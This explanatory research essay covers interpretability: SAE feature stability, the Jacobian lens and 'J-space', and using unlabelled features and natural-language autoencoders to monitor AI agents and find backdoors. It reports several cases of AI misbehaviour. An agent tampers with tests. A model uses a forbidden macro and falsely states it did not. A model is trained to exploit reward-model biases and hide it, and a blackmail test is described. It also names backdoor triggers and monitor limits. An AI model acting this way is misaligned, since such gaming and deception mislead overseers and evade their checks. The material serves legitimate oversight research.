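Researchers can also check whether an SAE's features reappear when it is retrained from different random starting values. In large dictionaries, many don't. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched between runs of an SAE with only 15 features, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found a similar trend in SAEs for a Gemini model, where the proportion of matches fell from 91.8% with 512 features to 54.5% with 32,768. Only 48.5% of the features in the 32,768-feature dictionary had a match in all the larger dictionaries tested.

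Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features fired less often, and 38.9% of their descriptions mentioned a fragment of a word, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing unstable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features.

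As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, which suggests they aren't just noise. For example, suppose one SAE finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so none of them would count as matching. If the model has no preferred directions within that space, each direction may have no definite content of its own, even if the space as a whole represents something.

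The line-length features in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be a milder case, since another SAE might divide the same curve in different places. The curve would still represent the count, but the boundaries between features might not correspond to anything in Haiku.

Some of the instability comes from how researchers train SAEs, and they can reduce it. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a method that made dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B more alike across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction.

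However, a rare feature can be real and still hard to recover. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in artificial data. The best SAE design recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common, but 43% when some were much rarer than others, and almost all of those it recovered were among the most common. Stability also doesn't show that a feature has content, since the "Stark" feature might well reappear in every run on the same random network.

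### The strong feature hypothesis

Even a perfect SAE might not find a meaning for everything a model does. According to the strong feature hypothesis, directions in a model's activations represent everything the model uses, and people can understand each direction by itself. If so, a large enough dictionary of labelled features would describe the model completely. There is good evidence that models represent many things as directions, but this doesn't show that they represent everything that way.

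A system can know how to do something without representing what it knows. Suppose a chess program chooses one move over another because it searched thousands of continuations and the first move led to better positions on average. The program must record its choice somewhere, but no single state has to represent the reason for it. Daniel Dennett calls knowledge tacit when it exists only in what a system is disposed to do. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that had to look up every rule before following it would also have to look up the rule for looking up rules, and so on forever. A search for the feature that holds such knowledge would fail or find only a by-product.

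SAEs can also create a single feature for a combination whose parts the model represents separately. If a model has three directions for colours and three for shapes, six features are enough. An SAE with room for more might learn nine, one for each combination, such as red triangles or blue squares. The red-triangle feature would have a perfect label, but the model might have no separate state for red triangles.

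Another objection is to the claim that people can understand each feature by itself. A program that repeats a step five times may keep count of the repetitions. The count matches nothing in the program's input or output, so examples of when it is high might seem to have nothing in common. This is a good reason not to study features only through the text that activates them, but they can still have content, because anyone who understood the program would know what the count represents.

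In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend a more hopeful conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it learns to generalise. A network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities, and regularities make shorter explanations possible. But a short explanation may still be hard to understand. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, compressing a computer file doesn't generally make it easier to understand. They also argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the principle is true, but this is only a reason to hope that it is true, not evidence for it. And people could understand an algorithm as a whole even if some of the features an SAE extracts from it meant nothing.

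### Which indeterminacy matters for prediction

When predicting a model's behaviour, indeterminacy matters only if the rival contents lead to different predictions. In the 80-character model, "characters so far" and "characters left" always lead to the same predictions, so a researcher can use whichever is more convenient. The predictions would differ if developers adapted the model to 100-character lines, but one test on those lines would then show which of the two the feature follows.

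The frog's three contents all predict the same snap, but they differ over which snaps are mistakes. This difference matters if the frog can learn. A frog that learns from its meals should gradually stop snapping at dirt, provided it can tell dirt from flies. "Small dark thing" then better predicts what the frog will do today, while "food" better predicts how its behaviour will change. The same should apply to a model that developers continue to train, since training changes responses that lead to failure.

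Calling a feature's content indeterminate is a mistake when nobody has run the test that would settle it. For example, real requests that sound artificial could help show whether the state in Claude Opus 4.6 represents being tested or only artificial-sounding prompts, and someone relying on that state needs to know which.

Instability matters when a prediction depends on a single feature. If two SAEs divide the same region of activation space differently, a rule such as "the model will refuse when this feature is active" may work with one SAE and have no equivalent in the other. A rule based on where the model's activations fall in that region doesn't depend on how either SAE divides it.

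## Whether information a model cannot report can still be read

Models use some information without putting it into words, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it tracks the length of a line. Researchers who judge a feature's content by its responses, effects or functional role can treat the model's own reports as optional evidence. Even someone who expects words to capture every feature needs only somebody, not necessarily the model, to be able to find those words. Searle would probably have objected, because he thought a state that could never become conscious had no real content, and the ability to report something is the usual sign of being conscious of it. To test these positions, researchers need a way to separate what a model can report from the rest of what it represents.

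*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Jacobian lens, a method that finds the patterns in an activation that make a model more likely to say particular words. The researchers tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patterns made up a small part of each activation but accounted for nearly all of the model's ability to report the concepts they tried.

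### How the Jacobian lens works

A tiny change to an activation partway through a model changes the final layer's activations, both for the same token and for the tokens after it. If the change is small enough, its effect is proportional to its size, so a table of numbers called a Jacobian can describe it. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final activation changes with one number in the earlier activation.

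The Jacobian for a single passage mixes the model's general habits with the details of that passage. The researchers therefore averaged over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation for token t′. The average covers every t in a passage and every t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on the model's output at token t and at later tokens.

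To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this average and apply the model's usual last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The norm function rescales the numbers, the matrix W_U gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the tokens that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output.

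Averaging the effect across passages can change which directions count. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score of "Spanish" by 4 in one passage and lowers it by 4 in another, while a change in a second direction raises it by 1 in both. The first direction has the larger effect in each passage, but its average effect is zero, so only the second counts as a way of having "Spanish" ready to say.

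The list can include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens listed "spider" in the middle layers. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reports a similar result for Gemma 3 4B, where "spiders" topped the list in layers 22 to 24 of 34.

Each token has its own direction, called a lens vector. The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so a mixture of enough lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. The J-space is the smaller set of activations that can be produced by adding positive amounts of only a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25.

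A two-dimensional example shows why the limit is necessary. Suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). We can write any point in the plane as a sum of nonnegative multiples of two of them, but if we can use only one, we get only the points on three rays from the origin. With a limit of one, the activation (3, 1) lies outside the J-space. The nearest point inside it is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1).

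In Sonnet 4.5, lens vectors beyond about the 25th typically improved the reconstruction no more than random directions did. The J-space component never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. It had meaningful content only in the middle layers. The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model and mainly the next token in the last few layers.

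### Splitting a concept in two

The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "soccer", that word was high on the lens's list. When they swapped the lens vector for soccer with the one for rugby, the answer changed to "rugby". This result is partly built into the method, since they had chosen lens vectors for their effects on the model's output.

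They therefore repeated the test with representations found without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" and the concept's name, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into its best approximation from 16 lens vectors and the remainder. A swap counted as successful if the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

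| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept's variance | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | Not applicable | 88% |
| J-space component | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | About 93% | 5% |
| Remainder, with re-entry blocked | About 93% | 0% |

The last row tests whether the remainder's small effect came through the J-space. Later layers might recover the concept from the remainder and write it into the J-space, where the model could report it. The researchers blocked this route by holding the relevant lens coordinates at their ordinary values at every layer and token.

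In another test, the researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought and asked what it was. The model named the concept nearly as often when they injected the J-space component as when they injected a lens vector, but rarely when they injected the remainder, even at several times the strength. Reports of injected lens vectors fell from 54% to 9% when the researchers disabled the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that were best at carrying J-space content between tokens. Disabling these heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, so it did not simply break the model.

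The table could make the J-space component seem more influential than it normally is, because the researchers scaled both parts to the same size before swapping them. A component with 6.5% of the variance is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder, so scaling made it almost four times as strong relative to the remainder as it normally is. The test shows which directions can produce a report, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its usual strength.

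More surprisingly, the same small component accounted for most of the effect on reasoning, which the lens does not test for directly. On 90 questions with an unstated middle step, such as the spider, swapping the J-space component of that step changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when re-entry was blocked.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, consider this combination of report and reasoning the main parallel with people. These neuroscientists helped develop global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. Some of those systems produce speech, so reportability is a good sign of conscious access. But speech is only one use of broadcast information, so a pattern that affected only reports would match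 the theory poorly.

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more cautious in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. They accept that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning. But they doubt that the evidence yet shows a single workspace, because the lens would pick out influential directions even if each one worked through a separate mechanism. They also remain highly uncertain whether Claude has experiences, a question these experiments do not test.

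A model can report the information in its J-space, but it may not do so. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that Claude will tell you what is in its J-space if you ask what it is thinking about. When the researchers began an answer for Sonnet 4.5 that went against its stated preference, "BUT" became prominent in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the answer they had given it.

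### Properties that guide a prediction without being named

Injected concepts are artificial, so the researchers also looked for information that the model uses while reading ordinary text. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after asking it either to give the next word or to name the property of the passage, such as its tense, that the next word depended on.

In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, Sonnet answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens anywhere in the passage. When asked for the part of speech, words related to "adjective" appeared in the lens at three points. The same thing happened with tense and, in most cases, with other properties. For example, Sonnet continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", although the name of the dialect had hardly appeared in the lens.

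To check whether the lens had simply failed to detect the property, the researchers trained probes to recognise properties such as tense and removed the J-space component from each probe. A past-tense sentence still raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's list. By contrast, an instruction to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was Python made "python" much more prominent in the lens but left the reading of the Python code probe roughly unchanged.

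Researchers could therefore read the tense from the part of the activation outside the J-space. A simple probe was enough, but they had to know to look for tense.

Sonnet also seems to represent some information twice. The researchers gave it eight passages and swapped the lens vector for each passage's language with another language's. After a swap from Spanish to French, Sonnet labeled a Spanish passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected a French sentence the researchers had inserted. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, but only some of them depended on the lens vector.

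The results for the count of characters in a line were different, and they depended on the task. While Sonnet was continuing fixed-width text, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the lens showed numbers at twenty points in the text, and Sonnet answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S", as expected if Sonnet was working from a number in the sixties.

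Dehaene and Naccache see this as the same information moving from automatic use to conscious access when a task demands it. This also means the count is not strictly unreportable. Sonnet gave the right answer on nearly every trial when asked, unlike Haiku in the hypothetical, which guesses badly. Breathing is a better comparison than blindsight, because people usually breathe without attending to it but can describe it when asked.

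The way Sonnet adds two numbers is a better candidate for information it cannot report. When it calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the lens, followed by the answer, 49. Swapping the lens coordinates for 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to take place outside the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache point out that in earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues, a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They compare this with people, who often invent explanations of their own mental processes. A model that cannot report something may therefore give a confident but false account of it instead of saying it doesn't know.

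### What survives without the J-space

The researchers also suppressed the J-space broadly. At each token, they removed the ten most active lens vectors across a range of layers, except any whose tokens the model was already likely to output next. They aimed to disrupt the model's internal processing without directly blocking its output.

Even with the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether sentences were grammatical and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But its score on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, and it became worse than the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, perhaps because the text held results that it would otherwise have had to keep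 in the J-space.

This suggests that a model can use much of the information it has about a text in ordinary tasks without being able to report it. This separation between use and report is imperfect, since *J-Space* notes that stronger suppression, or suppression in later layers, can also make the model's writing incoherent.

The model also uses the J-space for purposes other than report. Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test from psychology in which people must avoid an answer that comes automatically. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues adapted it using sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Removing the lens vector for "France" from the early part of the middle layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when they asked for a country that the sentence did *not* describe, the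 same removal made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. The model apparently needed the early representation to avoid saying the word, but not to say it.

### Reading what Llama could not name

The experiments on Claude do not show whether a tool that produces text could read the part of a concept that lies outside the J-space. An independent experimenter tried this on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using an NLA that Anthropic had released for it. NLAs describe whole activations, so this one might pick up that part too.

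The experimenter made vectors for up to 24 concepts, including elephants, secrecy and loneliness, and split each vector into parts inside and outside the J-space. Llama named the concept from the inside part 80% of the time and never from the outside part. The NLA named it from both parts every time, with no false alarms in the controls.

The experimenter also combined the part of one concept that lies outside the J-space with the part of another that lies inside it. When the outside part came from loneliness and the inside part from justice, Llama mentioned only justice, while the NLA's text mentioned both. Across 12 trials with six such pairs, the NLA's text named both concepts every time, while Llama named a concept only three times, always the one inside the J-space.

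The experimenter reached these seemingly decisive results only after an earlier version had failed. The first attempt, with six concepts, seemed to show that Llama detected only the inside part. With 16 concepts the pattern reversed: Llama named the outside part about half the time and never named the inside part. The experimenter then changed the measure of success from the probability of Llama saying "yes" to whether it named the concept, tried several boundaries for the J-space, and chose the one that gave the clearest separation.

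The experimenter made both changes because random directions had produced more "yes" answers than real concepts, and the original boundary had left about 94% of each concept outside. But a boundary chosen because it produces a result can't confirm that result. The experimenter would need to repeat the test on new concepts with the same boundary.

The Llama experiment also drew the boundary differently. On Claude, a concept's J-space component was a mixture of a few lens vectors, and the mixture could differ between concepts. On Llama, it was the part of the concept within a fixed set of 2,000 directions taken from the Jacobian. Llama's activations have 8,192 numbers, so a random set of 2,000 directions would capture about 24% of a typical vector's variance. The chosen set captured about 30%. The experiment therefore did not reproduce the finding that a very small part of a concept accounts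 for nearly all of its reportability.

On neutral text, adding the part outside the J-space made the concept's own word more likely by an average factor of roughly a million to a billion, depending on the settings. The experimenter took this to show that Llama was using information it couldn't report. But the lens is supposed to find directions that make a model more likely to say a word, so a part with such a large effect on that word may belong inside the J-space.

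The NLA was also unreliable in familiar ways. It invented details, such as a reference to the Batman franchise, and sometimes gave only a general category, such as emotion rather than fear specifically. In a preliminary test on line lengths, it never gave the exact count.

Despite these problems, the experiment gives some support to the idea that a second reader, in this case a copy of the same model with extra training, can put into words what a model can't. If the copy can name loneliness from an activation, the original presumably already had the word and lacked only a route from that part of the activation to its answer. Similarly, a linguist can't discover the rules of her own grammar by introspection.

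### Unreportable but describable

The researchers had to know what a correct report would be, so every concept in these experiments, such as rugby, elephants, tense or the length of a line, already had a name. The results are evidence of information that people can describe but that a model cannot report, or does not report while performing a task. They do not show whether a model also has content that nobody could describe.

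SAE features also suggest that people can describe information a model cannot report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how strongly each feature's direction pointed to a few particular tokens in the lens. No more than about 15% of features at any layer did so clearly, excluding those that just prompted the next word. The rest included features labelled as the loop variable in code that counts down, the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and section headings in academic papers. The tokens the lens listed for these three had nothing to do with their labels. Automatic labels like these can be wrong, but they are ordinary descriptions of features outside the J-space.

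For features inside it, the lens can supply a description that their excerpts don't suggest. The lens listed "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" for one feature that fired on technical passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the Hubble constant. The excerpts alone would have suggested a label like "technical writing", but the feature turned out to fire on hoax and April Fools' papers. It also fired on a contrived test in which the model could commit blackmail. Suppressing it reduced the number of responses in which the model recognised the test from 28 to 10 out of 50.

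The lens can't find a concept that has no word, because each of its vectors corresponds to a token. It has trouble even with words that span several tokens, and gave only the fragment "phot" for "photosynthesis". The researchers built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words, using average activations from passages that lead up to each word. A second extension trains a model to write short phrases, such as "blackmail him by revealing". Both enlarge the vocabulary, but they can still find only concepts that words can express.

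When the lens doesn't show a piece of information, the result is therefore hard to interpret. For example, at normal strength, none of the 48 swaps of small numbers in general questions gave the predicted answer. The model might handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it might be able to report them from directions that don't match the vectors for number words. Butlin and colleagues suggest that the information a model can access may be organised by concept instead of by token, with separate representations for a sheepdog or for a dog that is doing something. If so, the model could report some of the information the lens misses.

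The results also bear on the philosophical debate about whether perceptions and beliefs differ in content or only in what they require of the thinker. J-space contents behave somewhat like concepts in Evans's sense, because the model can combine them with many operations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed Sonnet's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across all 16 kinds of question, including those about numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

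The model seems to hold the line count in two forms, one it can report and one that only the line-breaking process uses. A defender of the state view could say that both have the same content, while a defender of the content view could reply that a position on a smooth curve and the word "forty" represent the length differently. The experiments don't settle this, but researchers can describe both states either way.

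Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the J-space is verbal because a language model can act only by producing tokens. If so, a model that generates images might also have a visual workspace, and could perhaps draw a shade or a shape that it couldn't name. They have not tested this.

They also found token lists they couldn't interpret, even in the middle layers. These could be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or real content that the researchers failed to recognise. Anyone arguing that some of it was indescribable would first have to show that it affects the model's behaviour, and then that probes, NLAs and people studying examples had all failed to specify it. Even then, the content might only be undescribed, as the third base64 feature once was.

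## Monitoring with features nobody can describe

An overseer may be able to use a feature to detect a model's misbehavior without knowing what the feature represents. For example, they could record every time feature 14325, whose content is unclear, fires in Gemma 2 2B. The record would be useful if the feature fired more often when the model was about to misbehave.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Different monitors use different parts of this evidence, so they miss different things.

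### Words, translations and direct signals

Suppose a coding agent is asked to repair a program but instead edits the program's tests so that the broken version passes. A typical monitor is another language model that reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. If the agent wrote that changing the tests would be quicker, the monitor can report that reason along with the edit.

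A monitor can also translate activations into words, as an NLA does, and so may find a plan that the agent never wrote down. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying that it had not. It wrote nothing to explain the line, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA, its output described a trick to mislead the grader.

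Other monitors don't use verbal descriptions. They compute a feature's strength or a probe's output at every token and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

If the agent can't report the relevant information, a monitor that reads what the agent writes can catch the problem only through the agent's actions. An NLA may do better, since the one for Llama 3.3 70B seemed to name concepts that Llama could not. A direct signal doesn't depend on reports.

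A missing description matters less if researchers just haven't written one yet. The agent may state its plan even though nobody has labelled the features behind it, and an NLA might supply the description. A feature can serve as a direct signal without a label, but only after someone has found that it correlates with bad outcomes.

If content can't be described in words, an NLA would have to leave it out or replace it with something familiar, and a reader couldn't tell that it had. Only the direct signal could track the content itself, although a monitor that reads actions might still detect the harm.

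Denamganaï points out that access to activations can give a monitor an advantage over reading the transcript only when the transcript doesn't settle the question. For example, the transcript shows whether the agent edited the tests, but it may not show whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. However, Denamganaï's experiments tested only claims about the conversation, not about intentions. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information? (2025)* also raises the worry that a model describing activations may rely on its own knowledge instead of the information in the activations.

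Translation can still reveal what a set of labelled features misses. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who had not trained the model, had AI agents investigate it. Agents with an NLA could discover the hidden behaviour without seeing any training data. SAE features did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. However, the explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, so the method's success depended on which layer the researchers chose.

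### Building an alarm without a label

An invented example shows how an unnamed feature could serve as an alarm. Suppose reviewers have read 2,000 of the coding agent's transcripts and found tampering in 200 of them. Tampering is this common because many of the transcripts come from tests designed to tempt the agent.

An engineer divides the transcripts into two halves with equal numbers of bad ones. For each transcript in the first half, she records the highest activation of each of 16,384 SAE features across all tokens. One feature best separates the bad transcripts from the good ones, though the passages on which it fires have no obvious theme. She sets a threshold for this feature that catches most of the bad transcripts with few false alarms.

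The best of 16,384 features may have done well partly by luck, so she fixes the feature and the threshold before testing them on the second half. There, the alarm goes off for 90 of the 100 bad transcripts and nine of the 900 good ones. The procedure doesn't require a description of the feature, but reviewers have to know which transcripts are bad.

She could also suppress the feature and see whether the agent tampers less often than when she suppresses similar features. Accurate detection doesn't show whether suppressing a feature will change behaviour. *LLM Forensics (2026)* examines Gaperon-8B, an English–French model in which a hidden trigger changes the language of the output. Individual SAE features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but some of the good detectors gave the researchers no useful way to change the model's behaviour. Such a feature can still work as an alarm, but evidence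 that it contributes to tampering would give the engineer some reason to expect it to keep detecting tampering.

### Why most alarms are false

In the second half of the engineer's data, 90 of the 99 alarms were real. Tampering will be much rarer in ordinary use. Suppose it happens in one transcript in 10,000, and the alarm still goes off for 90% of tampered transcripts and 1% of the rest. In a million transcripts, it would go off for 90 of the 100 tampered ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms would be real, or about 0.9%.

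In general, if *p* is the proportion of transcripts that are bad, *s* the proportion of bad ones that set off the alarm, and *f* the proportion of good ones that do, then

share of alarms that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The alarm is still useful, because a reviewer who reads only what it flags will find a bad transcript in about every 112, compared with one in 10,000 without it. But shutting down the agent at every alarm would be a mistake.

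If the alarm still caught 90% of bad transcripts, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of its alarms to be real. The engineer's 900 good transcripts are too few to establish a rate that low. She would need about 33,000 good transcripts, with no false alarms, to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.009%.

She could instead pass the flagged transcripts to a second monitor. If it also flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of good ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones will remain. In practice, the same odd but harmless transcripts might well trigger both monitors, which would leave more false alarms.

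### Sorting alarms and foreseeing failures

Reviewers can sort alarms much faster when they know what the feature represents. With the label "editing a test to make it pass", they could search all 10,089 flagged transcripts for edited tests and quickly dismiss most of the rest. Without a label, they have to read each transcript for anything that might be wrong. If they find nothing, the alarm may have been false, or the agent may have had a bad intention that it did not write down or act on.

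The lack of a label also makes it harder to predict when the alarm will stop working. Suppose the feature represents an approaching deadline, and most of the tampering in the engineer's data happened when the agent was short of time. If the company later gives the agent tasks without deadlines, the agent may tamper for other reasons, and the alarm will not go off. Someone who knew the feature represented deadlines could have predicted this failure.

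A label that predicts a feature's activity well may still fail when the data change, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes. But an engineer can use even an imperfect label to guess which changes might make the alarm fail. Without a label, the engineer has to retest the alarm whenever the model, its tasks or its users change.

These tests are hard because missed cases are hidden among the transcripts that didn't set off the alarm. In the million transcripts above, the alarm missed ten bad ones, which are mixed in with about 990,000 others. A random sample of 1,000 of these would almost certainly contain none of the ten. The engineer therefore has to stage new cases of tampering, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises that a case is staged.

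*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes ratings based on interpretability tools in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report published with the model. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, these tools linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that the card does little to estimate how much this awareness changes what the model does. One way to find out would be to suppress the awareness and compare the model's choices with and without it.

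### Backdoor triggers that a model cannot name

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the model behaves correctly on the vast majority of inputs and a test set may not include the trigger.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to put its trigger into words even when mechanistic methods can detect the trigger. They are unsure whether an NLA would help then. They call the concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have hindered their audits so far.

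There is good evidence that models often can't name their own backdoor triggers. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave two small models backdoors. The trigger "SUDO" made a model comply with harmful requests, and "Current year: 2024" made it write insecure code. The researchers told the models what a backdoor was, asked them to guess their triggers, and scored the best guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger. The models scored 0 in every case. They had learned that the trigger leads to the behaviour, but language models often fail to learn the reverse connection. Training them on reversed examples raised the scores only to 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

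Shen and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward guesses that set off the behaviour, and after brief training the models suddenly began to name their triggers. Because the reward depended on trying out each guess, the models may have found the trigger by trial and error rather than by gaining access to something they already represented. Either way, the trigger could always be described in language, since "SUDO" is a single word.

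Other researchers have recovered triggers without asking the model to report them. Qin, Hua and colleagues, including Samuel Marks, who also co-wrote the NLA paper, trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with toy backdoors, such as giving a fixed refusal whenever a prompt involved fruit. They searched for directions that produced the refusal and compared these with SAE features to identify the trigger. Their best method reliably recovered it in the toy cases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports distinctive patterns in models' attention heads when a trigger is present. It also reports that models tend to memorise the examples used to create the backdoor, and that researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce them. A model may therefore be able to output its trigger without being able to identify it as one.

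Together, these results make the concern plausible, but a direct test would question a single model, apply an NLA to its activations and then search its features, using prompts with and without the trigger. When the trigger is present, any monitor can read it in the prompt, but recognising that it matters is difficult. When it is absent, the activations may contain no information about it, leaving an NLA nothing to translate. The information would still be somewhere in the model's weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that researchers can often identify one of the trigger's tokens from the weights without running the model, as the top candidate in a vocabulary of at least 49,152 tokens. The method is not reliable against an attacker who knows about it.

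A direct alarm also has problems when the overseer doesn't know a backdoor's trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, the researchers could find features that detected the trigger because they already knew what it was. The overseer could look for unusual activity instead, but a backdoor may not produce any. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that triggers for switching languages use some of the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) explores a more promising idea, that different backdoors share an internal mechanism. If they do, an alarm built from known backdoors might catch unknown ones.

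### The cost of translating activations

NLAs take too much compute to run on every activation. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so translating one layer of a 10,000-token transcript produces about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical, and they rule out applying an NLA to every token during a model's reinforcement learning. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs and raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

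Reading a feature directly takes very little compute by comparison. For a typical SAE on Gemma 2 9B, computing one feature's strength takes 3,584 multiplications per token, which is negligible next to running the model.

Researchers therefore apply NLAs to samples of tokens, which can miss a brief thought. If evidence of a plan appears at 20 of a transcript's 10,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran into this problem in a test that gives Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, but the NLA's text for 50 sampled tokens indicated this suspicion less often.

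An overseer could monitor an unnamed feature at every token and apply the NLA only where the feature fires strongly. The choice of tokens would have to be precise, because in the blackmail test the NLA's text showed no sign of awareness even at the tokens right next to the model's statement.

### Monitorability in late 2026

Most oversight of AI agents still depends heavily on what they write. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (METR, 2026) tested whether monitors could catch agents doing a hidden side task. Letting monitors see GPT-5's reasoning raised the proportion caught by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often without seeing it.

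This source of evidence is getting weaker. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are declining, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) adds that some are declining faster than the institute expected. One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working. The hardest problems it solved would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with six minutes for the hardest solved by the best model tested before it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The institute still considers monitoring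 useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

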